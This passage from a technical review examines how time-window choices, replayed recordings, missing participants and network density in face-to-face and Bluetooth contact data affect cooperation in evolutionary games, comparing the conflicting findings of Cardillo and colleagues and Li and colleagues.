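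The number of neighbours per person may keep growing as the recording gets longer. Krings, Karsai and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of time window size and placement*, merged up to six months of calls by 2.1 million Belgian mobile phone customers. The first 30 days or so included 90% of the customers, but it took 149 days to include 90% of the links, and the average degree was still growing at the end. Frequent ties, which tend to lie within tight groups, appeared early, and one-off calls kept adding links afterwards. If face-to-face contact works the same way, longer recordings produce aggregated networks with a larger share of passing encounters.

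*Temporal Fidelity in Dynamic Social Networks* (2015) describes another way to thin out a record, called link sampling. For each pair, the researcher picks one random five-minute interval and applies the pair's state in that interval to the whole window. On average, the resulting network has as few links as a single interval does. But because the pairs' states come from different moments, this network may never have existed either.

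### Twenty seconds and two hours

Linking two people whenever they have at least one contact ignores how long they spend together. In the six-person record, A and B meet at three of the first eight steps and B and C at only one, but an eight-step snapshot gives both pairs the same link. The alternative is to weight each link by the number of contacts.

Weighting can change which player earns more. Suppose A and B cooperate, C defects, b = 1.5, and B meets A three times and C once. In the unweighted snapshot, B earns 1 from A and nothing from C, while C earns 1.5 from B. If every recorded contact counts as a separate game, B earns 3 from A and C still earns 1.5. Weighting favors cooperators who spend much of their time with each other over defectors who meet many people briefly.

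Li and colleagues dropped very short contacts as a robustness check and report that their main conclusion did not change. This suggests that passing encounters do not drive the result, but all the remaining links still count equally, so the check does not test what happens when an hour-long conversation counts for more than a five-minute one. Weights alone would not restore the lost timing information, since Ribeiro and colleagues found that their random-walker formulas also hold for weighted links.

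### Nights, weekends and the position of the cuts

The result also depends on where the first full window starts. If the six-person record is cut into five-step windows from step 3 instead of step 1, with steps 1 and 2 left as a short window of their own, turnover falls from 1.00 to 0.74.

A badly placed cut can merge situations that people experienced separately. *From temporal network data to the dynamics of social relationships* (Gelardi, Le Bail and colleagues, 2021) compares a middle school in Utah, where students changed classrooms between lessons, with a French elementary school, where they stayed in one room. At the middle school, contacts were stable during each lesson but changed from one lesson to the next, so a one-hour window that straddles two lessons gives a student neighbours from two classes at once. Krings and colleagues found that weekend and weekday calls differ not only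 in number but also in whom they connect. Weekend calls more often stay within close groups of friends and relatives, whereas weekday calls more often connect separate parts of the network. A window that covers a weekend may therefore represent a different kind of network from one that covers only weekdays.

At offices and schools, nights and weekends mainly produce empty snapshots. The 2013 school record spans about 18,200 intervals of 20 seconds, and Bauzá Mingueza and colleagues deleted the roughly three fifths with no contacts, leaving 7,374. Deleting empty intervals is convenient, but "time" then means position in the sequence of intervals with contacts, so Friday afternoon comes right before Monday morning.

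Keeping the empty windows distorts the turnover measure, because Li and colleagues assign a value of 0 to two successive empty snapshots. Suppose that people meet during ten consecutive hours of each day and that every link changes every hour. With nights deleted, turnover is 1. With nights kept, each day has nine comparisons between busy hours, two between a busy hour and an empty one, and 13 between empty hours, so average turnover falls to 11/24, or 0.46. Turnover values from studies that treat nights differently are therefore not comparable.

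Empty windows also use up rounds. Each snapshot gets g rounds, so a night hour gets as many as a lunch hour, although nothing can happen at night. A short last window also gets g rounds. With 24-hour windows, the fifth snapshot of the 2013 school record covers only about five hours but gets as many rounds as a full day. Bauzá Mingueza and colleagues fill a short last window with snapshots from the start of the record, which evens out the lengths but mixes the last day with the first.

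### Replaying the record

Recordings are too short to cover a whole simulation, so the sequence of snapshots restarts whenever it runs out. Li and colleagues run each game for a million rounds and then measure the share of cooperators over another 2,000. With one-hour windows and, say, 100 rounds per snapshot, one pass through the two and a half days of the Turin conference takes 5,900 rounds, so the simulation replays the conference about 170 times, or more than a year of recorded time.

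Replaying the record creates new paths for strategies to spread. In the six-person record, F first appears at step 11, after the contacts that connect A, B and C with the others, so F's strategy can reach only D and E. If the record repeats, D can pass F's strategy to C at step 9 of the second run, although C has no contacts after step 9 in the original record and might have gone home. C can then pass it to B at step 4 of the third run, and B to A one step later. With enough repeats, everyone can influence everyone else if the aggregated network is connected.

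Replaying the record also adds a jump from the last snapshot to the first. Li and colleagues include this jump in the turnover measure in the early version of their paper. For the six-person record, including it changes the turnover values from 0.77, 1.00 and 0.83 to 0.82, 0.92 and 0.83. The jump matters most when there are few snapshots. With 24-hour windows at the conference, one in every three network changes is the jump from the third day back to the first.

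Cardillo and colleagues also run their games until the share of cooperators settles. Five months of Reality Mining allow only about twenty updates when players update once a week, so their simulations presumably repeat the record too. The simulated population for a conference record is better understood as an imaginary group whose members meet as the conference participants did.

### Missing people

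People without badges reduce the number of recorded neighbours, as the previous section described, and can also split the recorded network in two. If C had not worn a badge, the six-person record would lose the links B–C and C–D. A and B would form one group and D, E and F another, with no path between them at any window length. A single cooperator could convert at most its own group, so its fixation probability would be zero whatever the benefit-to-cost ratio. C had only two contacts in fifteen steps, fewer than anyone else, but was the only connection between the groups.

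The office "linkers" are in a similar position, and nobody knows how many of the staff without badges were linkers. Li and colleagues report that their results hold when they use only subsets of each network, but they measure the share of cooperators, which is well defined even on a disconnected network. Fixation probabilities are more sensitive to disconnection.

### Two meanings of Δt

Papers on games and contact records use Δt for different quantities. For Li and colleagues, Δt is the aggregation window, and a separate parameter, g, sets how many times people play and update on each snapshot. For Cardillo and colleagues, Δt is the time between strategy updates, and the snapshots always keep the resolution of the recording. Players keep the same strategy and add up their payoffs over n snapshots. They then compare payoffs, possibly copy someone, and reset their payoffs to zero.

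With a Δt of one hour, the 2020 procedure produces one network, on which people update 100 times if g is 100, or once per 36 seconds of recorded time. The Reality Mining simulations divide the same hour into twelve five-minute networks and have people update once. Increasing Δt gives people more neighbours in every round of the 2020 procedure, whereas in the simulations of Cardillo and colleagues it gives them more experience before each decision, with repeated contacts counted each time. When Δt reaches the length of the recording, Cardillo and colleagues' game is played on a static network with weighted links, while the corresponding network of Li and colleagues is unweighted.

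Under the procedure of Cardillo and colleagues, players would collect the weighted payoffs from the example above in the first eight steps, with the cooperator B earning 3 and the defector C earning 1.5. Under the procedure's Fermi rule, C would copy B with probability 0.82 if it chose B for comparison. In the unweighted snapshot of the same eight steps, with proportional imitation, C would never copy B, and B would copy C with probability 1/6.

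In Zhao and colleagues' work, Δt is again an aggregation window, but it applies only to copying. People play with everyone they ever met during the recording but can copy only those they met in the current window, which lasts from 2 to 24 hours in the office, 4 to 24 in the school and 24 to 96 in the village. Someone isolated in a window still earns a payoff. Comparing results from these three studies at the same Δt is therefore not meaningful.

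### Choosing a window, or doing without one

Clauset and Eagle (2012), in *Persistence and periodicity in a dynamic proximity network*, looked for a natural window length in the data. They divided the October 2004 records of 66 Reality Mining participants into windows of 5 minutes to a day. The mean degree and the clustering, meaning the share of a person's neighbours who are also linked to each other, grew almost steadily with the window, so they could not choose a best length from these curves. They then looked for rhythms in the five-minute data and found peaks at periods of 24, 12 and about 8 hours. They proposed a window of 4.08 hours, half of the shortest period. At that window, the average person had 2.24 neighbours.

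This value seems to reflect the working day more than how long people stay with the same partners, and Clauset and Eagle expect other places to have other natural windows. Léo and colleagues object to methods of this kind because much of the activity takes place on time scales shorter than the daily rhythms, so such long windows lose a good deal of information. Their own method lengthens the window until the paths through the record begin to change. They call this length the saturation scale, and it is the longest window that is still safe for studying spreading processes. The method treats contacts as instantaneous, and they note that it would have to be adapted for contacts with a duration, such as conversations. They also describe methods with windows of varying length, in which each window stays open until the network in it stops changing much.

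Krings and colleagues instead asked which window length makes successive networks most alike, using a similarity measure equal to 1 minus turnover. For phone calls, similarity peaks at a window of about 30 days, longer than any of the badge recordings used in the games. They consider the question of a single correct window ill-posed because different features of the network appear at different window lengths.

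In *Universal time scales linking structure and dynamics in temporal networks*, de Meijere, Karsai and Iñiguez (2026) address nearly the opposite question, which is what window length makes links switch on and off most. They analysed 39 records, including face-to-face contacts from schools, hospitals, workplaces and conferences. If a pair is in contact during a share p of the windows, independently each time, the chance that it is absent in one window and present in the next is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 1/2. For contacts at random moments, p reaches 1/2 when the window is about 0.7 times the average gap between contacts. Bursty contacts need a longer window, sometimes longer than the recording. In most records, a large connected group of people already forms at windows shorter than the one that makes links switch most.

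The measure used by de Meijere and colleagues and the turnover measure can rank the same windows differently. If windows are independent, a pair present in a fraction p = 0.1 of them contributes a turnover of 0.95 and a pair with p = 0.5 contributes 0.67, but p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. Turnover ignores pairs absent from both snapshots, while de Meijere and colleagues count them. They also leave out pairs with fewer than ten contacts, which would remove many of the brief encounters in a badge record. The window at which the network changes most therefore depends on the measure, as does any result that relates cooperation to the speed of change.

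For a game, the relevant time scale is probably how often people reconsider their behaviour. Cardillo and colleagues illustrate this with stockbrokers, who may change strategy after a couple of interactions, and business partners, who need many to build trust. The methods above find rhythms, stable ties or intact paths in the contact data. They cannot determine how quickly people learn from each other, because sensors do not record it.

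Gelardi and colleagues update tie strengths with each contact instead of dividing the record into windows. Each person's tie to another has a strength between 0 and 1, starting at 0. When two people are in contact, their ties to each other rise by a fraction α of the remaining distance to 1, and their ties to anyone they are not in contact with at that moment fall by a fraction β. With α and β both set to 0.1, two contacts between A and B bring their ties to 0.19. B's contact with C at step 4 then lowers B's tie to A to 0.17 but leaves A's tie to B at 0.19, since A has met nobody else. After A and B meet again at step 5, these ties are 0.25 and 0.27, and B's tie to C is 0.09. Long and repeated contacts produce stronger ties, and recent contacts count more than old ones. Nights have no effect because strengths change only during contacts.

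To test their method, Gelardi and colleagues took one day of proximity data from 13 baboons and swapped the identities of two animals for two hours. The method, checked every 30 minutes, detected the swap over a wide range of values of α, but successive 30-minute windows did not. This does not show that the method can predict whom someone will imitate, and it replaces one free parameter, Δt, with two. However, it provides graded ties, which the snapshots of Li and colleagues lack, and a game could use these to set how often two people play or how likely one is to copy the other. The test did not identify a best value of α, and nobody has estimated either parameter from how people copy one another.

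## Cooperation on the static network of all recorded contacts

Combining all recorded contacts into one network avoids having to choose a time window, and the theory for static networks then applies without adjustment. Studies of changing contacts use this network as their baseline, so their conclusions depend partly on how well cooperators do on it.

### Density

Aggregated contact networks can be very dense. In the two Bluetooth recordings, the average person has about 42 neighbours (Reality Mining) and about 70 (INFOCOM'06), while the average node in the classic scale-free simulations has about four.

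The threshold formula for regular graphs roughly estimates how this density affects cooperation under death-birth copying, averaged payoffs and weak selection. The table shows the results for five recordings, assuming that everyone in a recording has the average number of neighbours.

| Recording | People | Mean degree | Share of the others met | (b/c)* on a regular graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 100 | 15.1 | 15% | 21 |
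| High school, 2013 | 327 | 35.6 | 11% | 45 |
| Hospital ward | 75 | 30.4 | 41% | 156 |
| Reality Mining | 100 | 42.3 | 43% | 268 |
| INFOCOM'06 | 78 | 70 | 91% | −86 |

The threshold depends mostly on the share of the group that a person meets. People at the school had more partners than people on the ward (36 against 30), but they met a ninth of their group while people on the ward met two fifths, so the ward's threshold is more than three times as high. At INFOCOM'06 people met more than half of the group, so the threshold is negative, and selection would favour giving up 1 unit of payoff to reduce a neighbour's payoff by more than 86.

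The Reality Mining value is so close to the change of sign that its exact size means little. With 45 neighbours each instead of 42, the formula gives 441, and a few more weeks of recording might add that many neighbours. The difference hardly matters in practice, since few kinds of help have a benefit-to-cost ratio of even 100.

The Science Gallery in Dublin is at the other extreme. For a day with, say, 400 visitors who have about 8 partners each, the formula gives 8.3, which appears to be the most favorable value for cooperation in any of the recordings. But the formula also assumes that a strategy can eventually reach everyone, which was impossible on quiet days when the gallery network split into clusters.

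### Unequal numbers of neighbours

People in these recordings do not all have the same number of neighbours, and for small, dense groups this changes the result a good deal. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, derive an approximate threshold that includes degree heterogeneity. For a network whose links all count equally, their condition comes to

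(b/c)* ≈ (N − 2η) / (N/k − 2η)

Here k is the mean degree, and η is the mean of the squared degrees divided by the square of the mean degree. Equivalently, η is 1 plus the square of the ratio of the standard deviation of the degrees to their mean. If everyone has the same degree, η is 1 and the formula reduces to the one for regular graphs. On a star, the formula's denominator is zero, which agrees with the exact result that a star never supports cooperation.

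Wang and colleagues apply the approximation to the karate club network, which records friendships among the 34 members of a university club. They get a threshold of 7.35, compared with 5.8 for a regular graph with the same number of people and links.

In a large, sparse network N/k is in the hundreds, so subtracting 2η barely changes it. In Reality Mining N/k is only 2.37, so the threshold is negative for any η above 1.18, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18 partners around the mean of 42. On the hospital ward the threshold becomes negative above an η of 1.23, or a standard deviation of about 15 partners around a mean of 30. Neither spread would be extreme for a group in which some people are around all day and others rarely are, so the Reality Mining threshold may well be negative too.

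The approximation came within about 5% of the exact threshold on synthetic networks, but those averaged only four neighbours per person. Near the change of sign, the denominator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error could reverse its sign. The approximation may also understate how much hubs hinder cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki, 2025) cites the condition that b/c must exceed the average degree of people's neighbours on large heterogeneous networks, whereas the approximation tends to the plain average degree.

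### Thresholds calculated on recorded contacts

Zhao and colleagues calculated static thresholds for the office, the school and the village, using the donation game, death-birth copying, averaged payoffs and a selection strength of 0.01. All three are positive, so a large enough benefit would make selection favour cooperation. The rough guide predicts positive thresholds for the office and the school, since the average person there met well under half of the others. They also confirmed on synthetic networks that unequal degrees raise the threshold when people copy the same neighbours they play with.

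In *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, Meng, McAvoy and Li (2024) calculated a positive threshold for the office and a negative one for the hospital ward. These results are not purely static, because people in the model can copy anyone they ever met but play only with the people they are meeting at the time, in the order of the recording.

The regular-graph formula gives the ward a positive threshold of 156, so it must leave out something that matters. Unequal degrees alone could explain the discrepancy, because nurses presumably met far more people than patients did. The order of contacts also plays some part, since rearranging the ward's snapshots made the threshold positive. Measuring how much each contributes would require the ward's threshold on the purely static network.

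Negative thresholds also occur outside the hospital and Bluetooth phone networks. Meng and colleagues computed static thresholds for three types of scale-free network with 100 to 150 nodes and mean degrees from 10 to 100, and found negative thresholds in some networks of each type.

Under death-birth copying and weak selection, two predictions from synthetic graphs seem to hold for real contacts: density raises the threshold for cooperation, and unequal degrees usually raise it further. Both predictions depend on the update rule. Under birth-death copying or the Fermi rule, selection never favours cooperation in the donation game, at any density. Wang and Su confirmed this on all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight nodes. Even under death-birth copying, just over half of these networks could not support cooperation.

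### Group games on four other networks

People at a conference often talk in groups, but the donation game reduces a group to separate pairs. Wang and Su worked out thresholds for the public goods game instead. Each person hosts a group of themselves and all their neighbours, and joins the groups their neighbours host. In every group, each cooperator contributes to a pot, the pot grows by a factor of r, and all members share it equally, including those who contributed nothing. The threshold r* is the value of r above which selection favours cooperation.

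They compared the two games on four empirical networks, none of which is a sensor recording of people:

- alliances among 16 tribes in the highlands of New Guinea;
- 29 Australian seventh-graders, linked by whom they would prefer to work with;
- feeding relations among 69 groups of organisms in the Everglades;
- body contact among 17 barn swallows.

On all four networks, r* was between 1.4 and 2.3 times the mean degree across three update rules and two ways of counting payoffs. In the donation game, some rules gave negative thresholds. Where the threshold was positive, it was at least 9 times the mean degree for the swallows and at least 23 times for the tribes.

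For the network of 16 tribes, which has a mean degree of 7.25, the regular-graph formula gives a threshold of 68, while the lowest positive value that Wang and Su report is about 169. In the approximation with η, a degree standard deviation of a quarter of the mean would produce a gap of this size. Wang and Su also conclude that the thresholds for the group game are stricter on these real networks than on regular graphs with the same mean degree.

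Cooperation does much better in the group game than in the donation game on these networks, partly because the group game stops being a dilemma. A cooperator receives a share of its own contribution, so once r exceeds the size of the group, it gets back more than it contributes even if nobody else contributes. For the tribes, r* is at least 13 and the average group has about 8 members, so a contributor in a group of that size gets back about 1.6 for each unit it contributes. Wang and Su acknowledge that this may no longer count as a social dilemma. They add that self-interest alone does not settle the outcome, because players copy whoever earns more. On a complete graph, cooperation fails at any r because free-riders always earn more than the contributors around them.

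That exception matters for INFOCOM'06, whose network is only 273 links short of complete. Among the small networks that Wang and Su ranked, only the complete graph never supports cooperation in the group game, and the next worst is very similar to it, so group play would probably do little for cooperation at INFOCOM'06. The aggregated network is also a strange basis for a group game because the average Reality Mining participant would host a group of 43 people who may never have all been in one room.

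### Copying the best neighbour

A decade before the sensor studies, *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks*, by Holme, Trusina and colleagues, ran the weak prisoner's dilemma on two internet communities with about 29,000 and 50,000 members, an email network of about 40,000 addresses, and the karate club network. Players added up their payoffs and copied the highest scorer in their neighbourhood, which makes selection as strong as possible. They occasionally switched strategy at random.

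On a grid, the share of cooperators in this game settles into small fluctuations. On the online networks, it stayed near one level for a long time and then jumped to another, with brief spikes in between. One well-connected person changing strategy could set off such a jump, but only at the right moment. On average, only about half of the ten people with the most contacts were also among the ten whose switching changed the outcome most.

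Holme and colleagues traced the jumps to hubs with few links to each other. In one internet community, the ten best-connected members had on average 1.6 links among themselves, compared with 6.0 after random rewiring that kept everyone's degree. Two hubs that are not neighbours can hold opposite strategies for a long time, each with its own followers. Removing the links among the top hubs of an artificial scale-free network produced similar jumps, while linking all the top hubs to each other eliminated the levels and made the spikes larger.

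They left open whether offline networks have this structure. The karate club, their only offline example, had almost no cooperators most of the time. In a dense contact network, the hubs have very probably met each other. At INFOCOM'06, nobody can have 11% more neighbours than the average, and the best-connected people must have met nearly everyone, including each other.

Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez used the same copying rule on two other networks in *Mesoscopic structure conditions the emergence of cooperation on social networks* and found that communities affect cooperation as well as hubs. One network links 1,133 email addresses at a Spanish university that exchanged messages in both directions. The other links 10,680 users of the encryption program PGP who vouched for each other's keys. Half the players began as cooperators.

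On the email network, almost everyone cooperated when b was just above 1, but only about 15% did when b was close to 2. On the PGP network, the share of cooperators varied by 10% at most over nearly the whole range of b. After rewiring that kept each person's degree but broke up the communities, the two networks gave very similar results, so their degrees could not explain the original difference.

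The email communities had many links between them, and their members had fairly equal degrees. The PGP communities had few links between them, and many centred on a local hub. Lozano and colleagues argue that a local hub keeps its community on one strategy and stops outside influence from spreading. They tested this on artificial networks of 10,000 players in 75 communities and reproduced both patterns. In the PGP-like version, the share of cooperators stayed close to its initial value of one half, which suggests that the communities froze rather than that cooperation won. However, they report that other starting shares gave similar results.

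The office differs from both networks. Its departments are communities with few links between them, like those of the PGP network, but few people in the badge data have very many partners. In the tests by Lozano and colleagues, cooperation reached a lower maximum and fell more sharply as b rose on artificial networks with few links between communities and no local hubs. If that result holds for a group of 100, an office is less favorable to cooperation than its moderate number of contacts suggests. This is an inference, since the artificial networks were a hundred times larger.

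Defection should take over the INFOCOM'06 network, where nearly everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. A defector there meets almost the same cooperators as its neighbours do but earns b from each instead of 1, so the top scorer is almost always a defector, and everybody copies it. Very high density also hurts cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma under weak selection with death-birth copying, so the prediction depends little on which of the two rules is used. Hubs help cooperation under strong selection only in large, sparse networks, and few contact recordings produce such networks.

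### The static network as a baseline

The thresholds above do not account for how long people spend together, but the approximation by Wang and colleagues can include this as link weights. The term 1/k then becomes the chance that two contacts picked at random from one person's record are with the same partner. People with longer records count for more in the average.

As an invented example, suppose that everyone in Reality Mining had 42 partners and the same total contact time, but split 80% of that time evenly among six partners and the rest evenly among the other 36. The chance of picking the same partner twice would then be 0.108, as if each person had about nine partners, and the threshold would fall from about 260 to 11. Contact time in the badge recordings is very unequal, so some effect of this kind seems likely, provided that people both play with and copy their partners in proportion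 to the time they spend together.

The threshold for cooperation also depends on which links are strong. Wang and colleagues found that it falls when links between people with few neighbours are strong and links between hubs are weak. This pattern lowered the threshold on all 13 empirical networks they examined, including contact networks from a school and a workplace, and halved it for the karate club. In some of the badge recordings, however, contact time followed nearly the reverse pattern, because people with more partners also spent more time with each.

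Cardillo and colleagues include contact time in their static baseline by counting every repeated contact as another game. The result agrees with published simulations on static networks, but the comparison is less direct than it looks. The Reality Mining record has 41,291 snapshots, most with 100 to 200 links, so the average player accumulates payoffs from roughly 80,000 to 165,000 games before deciding. Under the Fermi rule with their selection strength of 1, a player copies a neighbour who is only 5 points ahead with 99% probability. In this baseline, the rule therefore amounts to always copying a richer neighbour, although in principle it allows mistakes.

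The aggregated network is thus a harder baseline to beat in some studies than in others. Under death-birth copying and weak selection, an unweighted network as dense as Reality Mining's is so unfavourable to cooperation that a sparser one could support more of it simply by having fewer links. If a study finds more cooperation with changing contacts than on such a baseline, part of the difference may come from the baseline's extra links. Cardillo and colleagues, who add up payoffs over repeated contacts, found the aggregated network the most favourable case they tried.

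The unweighted network is a tolerable baseline for the office and the school, because most people there never met most of the others, but it is a poor one for Reality Mining and INFOCOM'06. A weighted network would be fairer, and so would a static network with about as many links as people use between two decisions, though that number is unknown.

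## Two studies that disagree on whether changing contacts help cooperation

Cardillo and colleagues concluded that the way social contacts change over time favours selfish behaviour. A few years later, Li and colleagues concluded that it generally favours cooperation. Both groups started with a random half of the players cooperating, let contacts change as recorded regardless of what the players did, and used a static network of all recorded contacts as the baseline. They used different recordings, treated repeated contacts differently in the baseline, and let players reconsider whether to cooperate at different rates. The last difference probably explains most of the disagreement.

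### Many snapshots for each decision

Cardillo and colleagues studied a family of games in which two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector facing a cooperator earns T, which ranges from 0 to 2, and the exploited cooperator earns S, which ranges from −1 to 1. When T is above 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if S is negative, a weak prisoner's dilemma if S is 0, and a snowdrift game if S is positive. When T is below 1, it is a stag hunt if S is negative, where the best reply is to do whatever the partner does, and the harmony game if S is positive, where cooperating earns more against either type. For each update interval, they averaged 50 runs of every game to map cooperation across T and S.

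They varied how long players collect payoffs before each decision. In Reality Mining, the intervals between decisions were one hour, one day, one week, one month, two months and the whole record of almost five months. At INFOCOM'06, they were 4, 10 and 30 minutes; 1, 2, 8 and 10 hours; and all four days. An hour of Reality Mining contains 12 snapshots, and two months contain about 17,000.

In both recordings, the part of the map where everybody ended up cooperating grew as the interval between players' decisions lengthened. In Reality Mining it stopped growing at an interval of two months, beyond which the map was practically the same as on the static network. Once the interval was long enough, the remaining differences lay mostly along the border between games in which everybody cooperates and games in which everybody defects, so the interval matters most for dilemmas of moderate severity.

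Cardillo and colleagues explain this by how well connected people are between two decisions. They merged the contacts within each interval and measured the share of people in the largest connected group. Cooperation reached the static level at about the interval length where this group included nearly everyone. With short intervals, people were in small groups whose membership changed slowly, where defection spreads easily.

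The effect is strong enough to defeat cooperation in the harmony game. With T = 0.9 and S = 0.2, the values from the INFOCOM'06 example, cooperators always earn more than defectors in a population where everybody meets everybody. But if a cooperator and a defector in Reality Mining spend an hour together and meet nobody else, the cooperator earns 2.4 over the 12 snapshots and the defector earns 10.8. Under the Fermi rule with strength 1, the cooperator then copies the defector with a probability above 99.9%. If the cooperator also spends the hour with two other cooperators, it earns 26.4, and the defector almost certainly copies it instead.

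Some of the low cooperation at short decision intervals could also come from when the devices were switched on. The INFOCOM'06 recording opens with a long period of few links and many separate groups, and a large connected group forms only later. With decisions every four minutes, the initial cooperators have to survive this period first. Copying cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses, so if all 78 participants stopped cooperating early, cooperation could not return, however favourable the later contacts were.

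Besides changing how many people players meet, a longer interval makes copying more reliable, because payoffs accumulate while the strength of selection stays at 1. If a neighbour is ahead by an average of 0.1 per snapshot, the lead is 1.2 after an hour in Reality Mining, and a player copies the neighbour with probability 0.77. After a day the lead is 28.8 and copying is practically certain. Changing the update interval therefore doesn't isolate the effect of time, though reliability is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Cardillo and colleagues found qualitatively similar results for a broad range of selection strengths.

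The number of games per decision matters even on networks that never change. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, each step of the simulation is either an interaction or a strategy update, and a parameter sets how likely each is. Grids supported the most cooperation when the two were about equally frequent, and scale-free networks when roughly one step in four was an interaction, so cooperation did not keep rising as updates became rarer. If the same holds for people in a contact record, the gain at long intervals comes from linking more of them together before they decide, and the extra games with the same partners add little. This is only a hint, though, because the two studies use different copying rules.

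### Many decisions on each snapshot

Li and colleagues instead ran g rounds of play and copying on each snapshot. They used the weak prisoner's dilemma and the recordings of the conference, the office and the two school years. A player's payoff comes from the latest round alone.

In all four recordings, cooperators were more common than on the static network over a broad range of g, at almost every value of the temptation b. This held even for short windows, which surprised the researchers, because short windows spread the links over many sparse snapshots and leave little structure in which cooperators can cluster. The changing network did worse than the static one only when g was small. The researchers attribute this to cooperative clusters having no time to settle before the network changes. The text gives no threshold for a small g.

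An example with four players shows why the number of rounds could matter so much. Suppose A, B and C cooperate and are all linked to each other, while D defects and is linked only to A. With b = 1.5, A earns 2 and D earns 1.5. Under imitation in proportion to the payoff difference, D copies A with probability 0.5 / (1.5 × 3) = 1/9 in each round, and A never copies D. If the network changes after one round, D is probably still defecting. The chance that D has switched to cooperation is 69% after ten rounds and nearly 1 after a hundred. A cooperator linked only to a defector switches to defection in the first round. In a thin snapshot, cooperation therefore loses players immediately but gains them over many rounds, so a larger g mostly adds gains.

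Once the strategies on a small, fixed network have settled, more rounds change nothing. With a thousand rounds on an hour of conference contacts, they probably settle long before the snapshot ends. The simulation is then a series of separate static games on sparse networks, each starting from the previous game's final strategies.

Li and colleagues also built synthetic temporal networks, in case some peculiarity of the four recordings had helped cooperators. They started with a static network of 1,000 nodes with an average of ten neighbours, either a random graph or a scale-free graph. From it they made 100 snapshots, each containing a randomly chosen fraction p of the links. Cooperators again did better than on the static network, with almost any amount of change. Cooperators also did better on scale-free graphs than on random ones, as in the classic static simulations. The advantage over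 the static network shrank as p rose.

In the early version of the paper, Li and colleagues also drew a separate graph for every snapshot, with an average of four neighbours per node, so successive snapshots shared no underlying network. The result was the same, and it also held in the activity-driven model, where people become active at random and link to random others. Cardillo and colleagues had used that model as a comparison.

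Cooperation also gains on the synthetic snapshots, which have no departments, lunch breaks or repeated conversations, so the gain on real contacts does not need anything specific to real contacts. The synthetic prediction holds on the sensor data, at least for large g, but the sensor data add little to the explanation.

### Where the two protocols differ

| | Cardillo and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
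|---|---|---|
| One snapshot | 2 or 5 minutes of Bluetooth scans | 1 to 24 hours of badge contacts |
| Payoffs behind a decision | All games since the last decision, over n snapshots | One round with the neighbours in one snapshot |
| Decisions per snapshot | 1/n, at most 1/2 | g, at least 1 |
| Recorded time between decisions | 4 minutes to 2 months | Window length divided by g |
| Copying rule | Fermi rule with strength 1, mistakes possible | Proportional imitation, no mistakes |
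| Static baseline | Weighted by repeated contacts, one decision per pass through the record | Unweighted, one decision per round |
| Less cooperation than the baseline | At intervals below about 2 months (Reality Mining) | At small g |

The choice of game probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues repeated their simulations with the stag hunt, the snowdrift game and a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator facing a defector earns less than a defector facing a defector. Changing networks still supported more cooperation than static ones. The earlier maps cover the same kinds of game. The copying rule probably doesn't explain it either, because the result held when players could imitate neighbours who earned less. It also held when players updated one at a time instead of all at once.

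The baseline matters more, because the unweighted aggregated network probably supports less cooperation than the weighted one. Cooperation is higher than on a static network in one study and lower in the other, but the static networks differ, so both results could be true of the same simulation.

The two studies also used entirely different recordings, and Reality Mining and INFOCOM'06 are much denser than the badge records. Each study could have used the other's recordings. A simple test would apply one copying rule to one recording, vary the time between decisions from seconds to months, and compare the results with both baselines.

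### Is cooperation lowest when the two speeds match?

The two studies can be compared by the number of decisions each player makes per network snapshot. Cardillo and colleagues studied rates below 1. Their most frequent updates came every two snapshots at INFOCOM'06 and every twelve in Reality Mining, and cooperation rose as decisions became rarer. Li and colleagues studied rates of 1 and above, and cooperation did better once players made many decisions per snapshot. Both found the least cooperation near a rate of 1, where people decide about as often as the network changes. On this reading the results are compatible, with cooperation rising as the rate moves away from 1 in either direction.

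Li and colleagues give a related explanation, noting that the earlier study used a single game per snapshot (g = 1) and comparatively infrequent strategy updates. In their own results, cooperation was also lower than on the static network when g was small. This explains why the earlier result was negative, but not the trend within it. If infrequent updates were the cause, updating every two months should have given the worst outcome, but it gave the best.

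The "g = 1" in this account also covers two different procedures. In the 2020 protocol, one round per snapshot means one game and one chance to copy. At an hourly interval in Reality Mining, players have 12 games for each chance to copy, and payoffs carry over from one snapshot to the next. Waiting is worthwhile only because payoffs carry over. A player who decides once a week has a week's payoffs from everyone it met, which is a sample of the weighted static network. If it counted only the snapshot in which it decided, it would judge its neighbours on five minutes of contact however long it waited.

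Models without this memory suggest that rare decisions do not help on their own. Zhao and colleagues report that when people play and copy on the same changing network, frequent switching can raise the critical benefit-to-cost ratio above the static value, or make selection oppose cooperation at any ratio. Payoffs in that kind of model come only from the current snapshot. A value of g that gives each person many decisions in the 2020 study can also give them almost none here, because only one randomly chosen player updates per round. With ten rounds per snapshot and a hundred people, at least ninety never reconsider before the network changes.

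Counting snapshots also exaggerates how fast the Bluetooth networks change, because successive five-minute snapshots share many links. Cardillo and colleagues found that a link's activity stays correlated for six to eight hours in Reality Mining and three to four hours at INFOCOM'06. With decisions every four minutes, INFOCOM'06 participants made 45 to 60 decisions while their contacts stayed similar. By this measure, they made decisions much faster than the network changed. Li and colleagues found a gain under that condition, yet four minutes was the worst interval at INFOCOM'06.

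So the match of speeds cannot be the only thing that matters. The sparseness of the short-interval networks may also matter, since small persistent groups give defectors an advantage that more decisions only speed up. The opening hours of the INFOCOM'06 record and the weighted baseline are other possible factors. "Worst when the speeds match" is a fair summary of the two sets of results if the network's speed means the rate at which the simulation moves to a new snapshot. It is a weaker claim about people, because it depends on how one measures the network's speed and on whether players remember earlier payoffs.

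### How fast people would have to change their minds

In the simulations by Li and colleagues, the recorded time between two decisions is the window length divided by g, which they set as high as 5,000. The table shows this calculation for the conference, whose record contains 59 one-hour windows or three 24-hour windows.

| Window | g | Time between decisions | Passes through the record in a million rounds |
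|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 6 minutes | 1,695 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 17 |
| 1 hour | 5,000 | 0.7 seconds | 3.4 |
| 24 hours | 10 | 2.4 hours | 33,333 |
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 333 |
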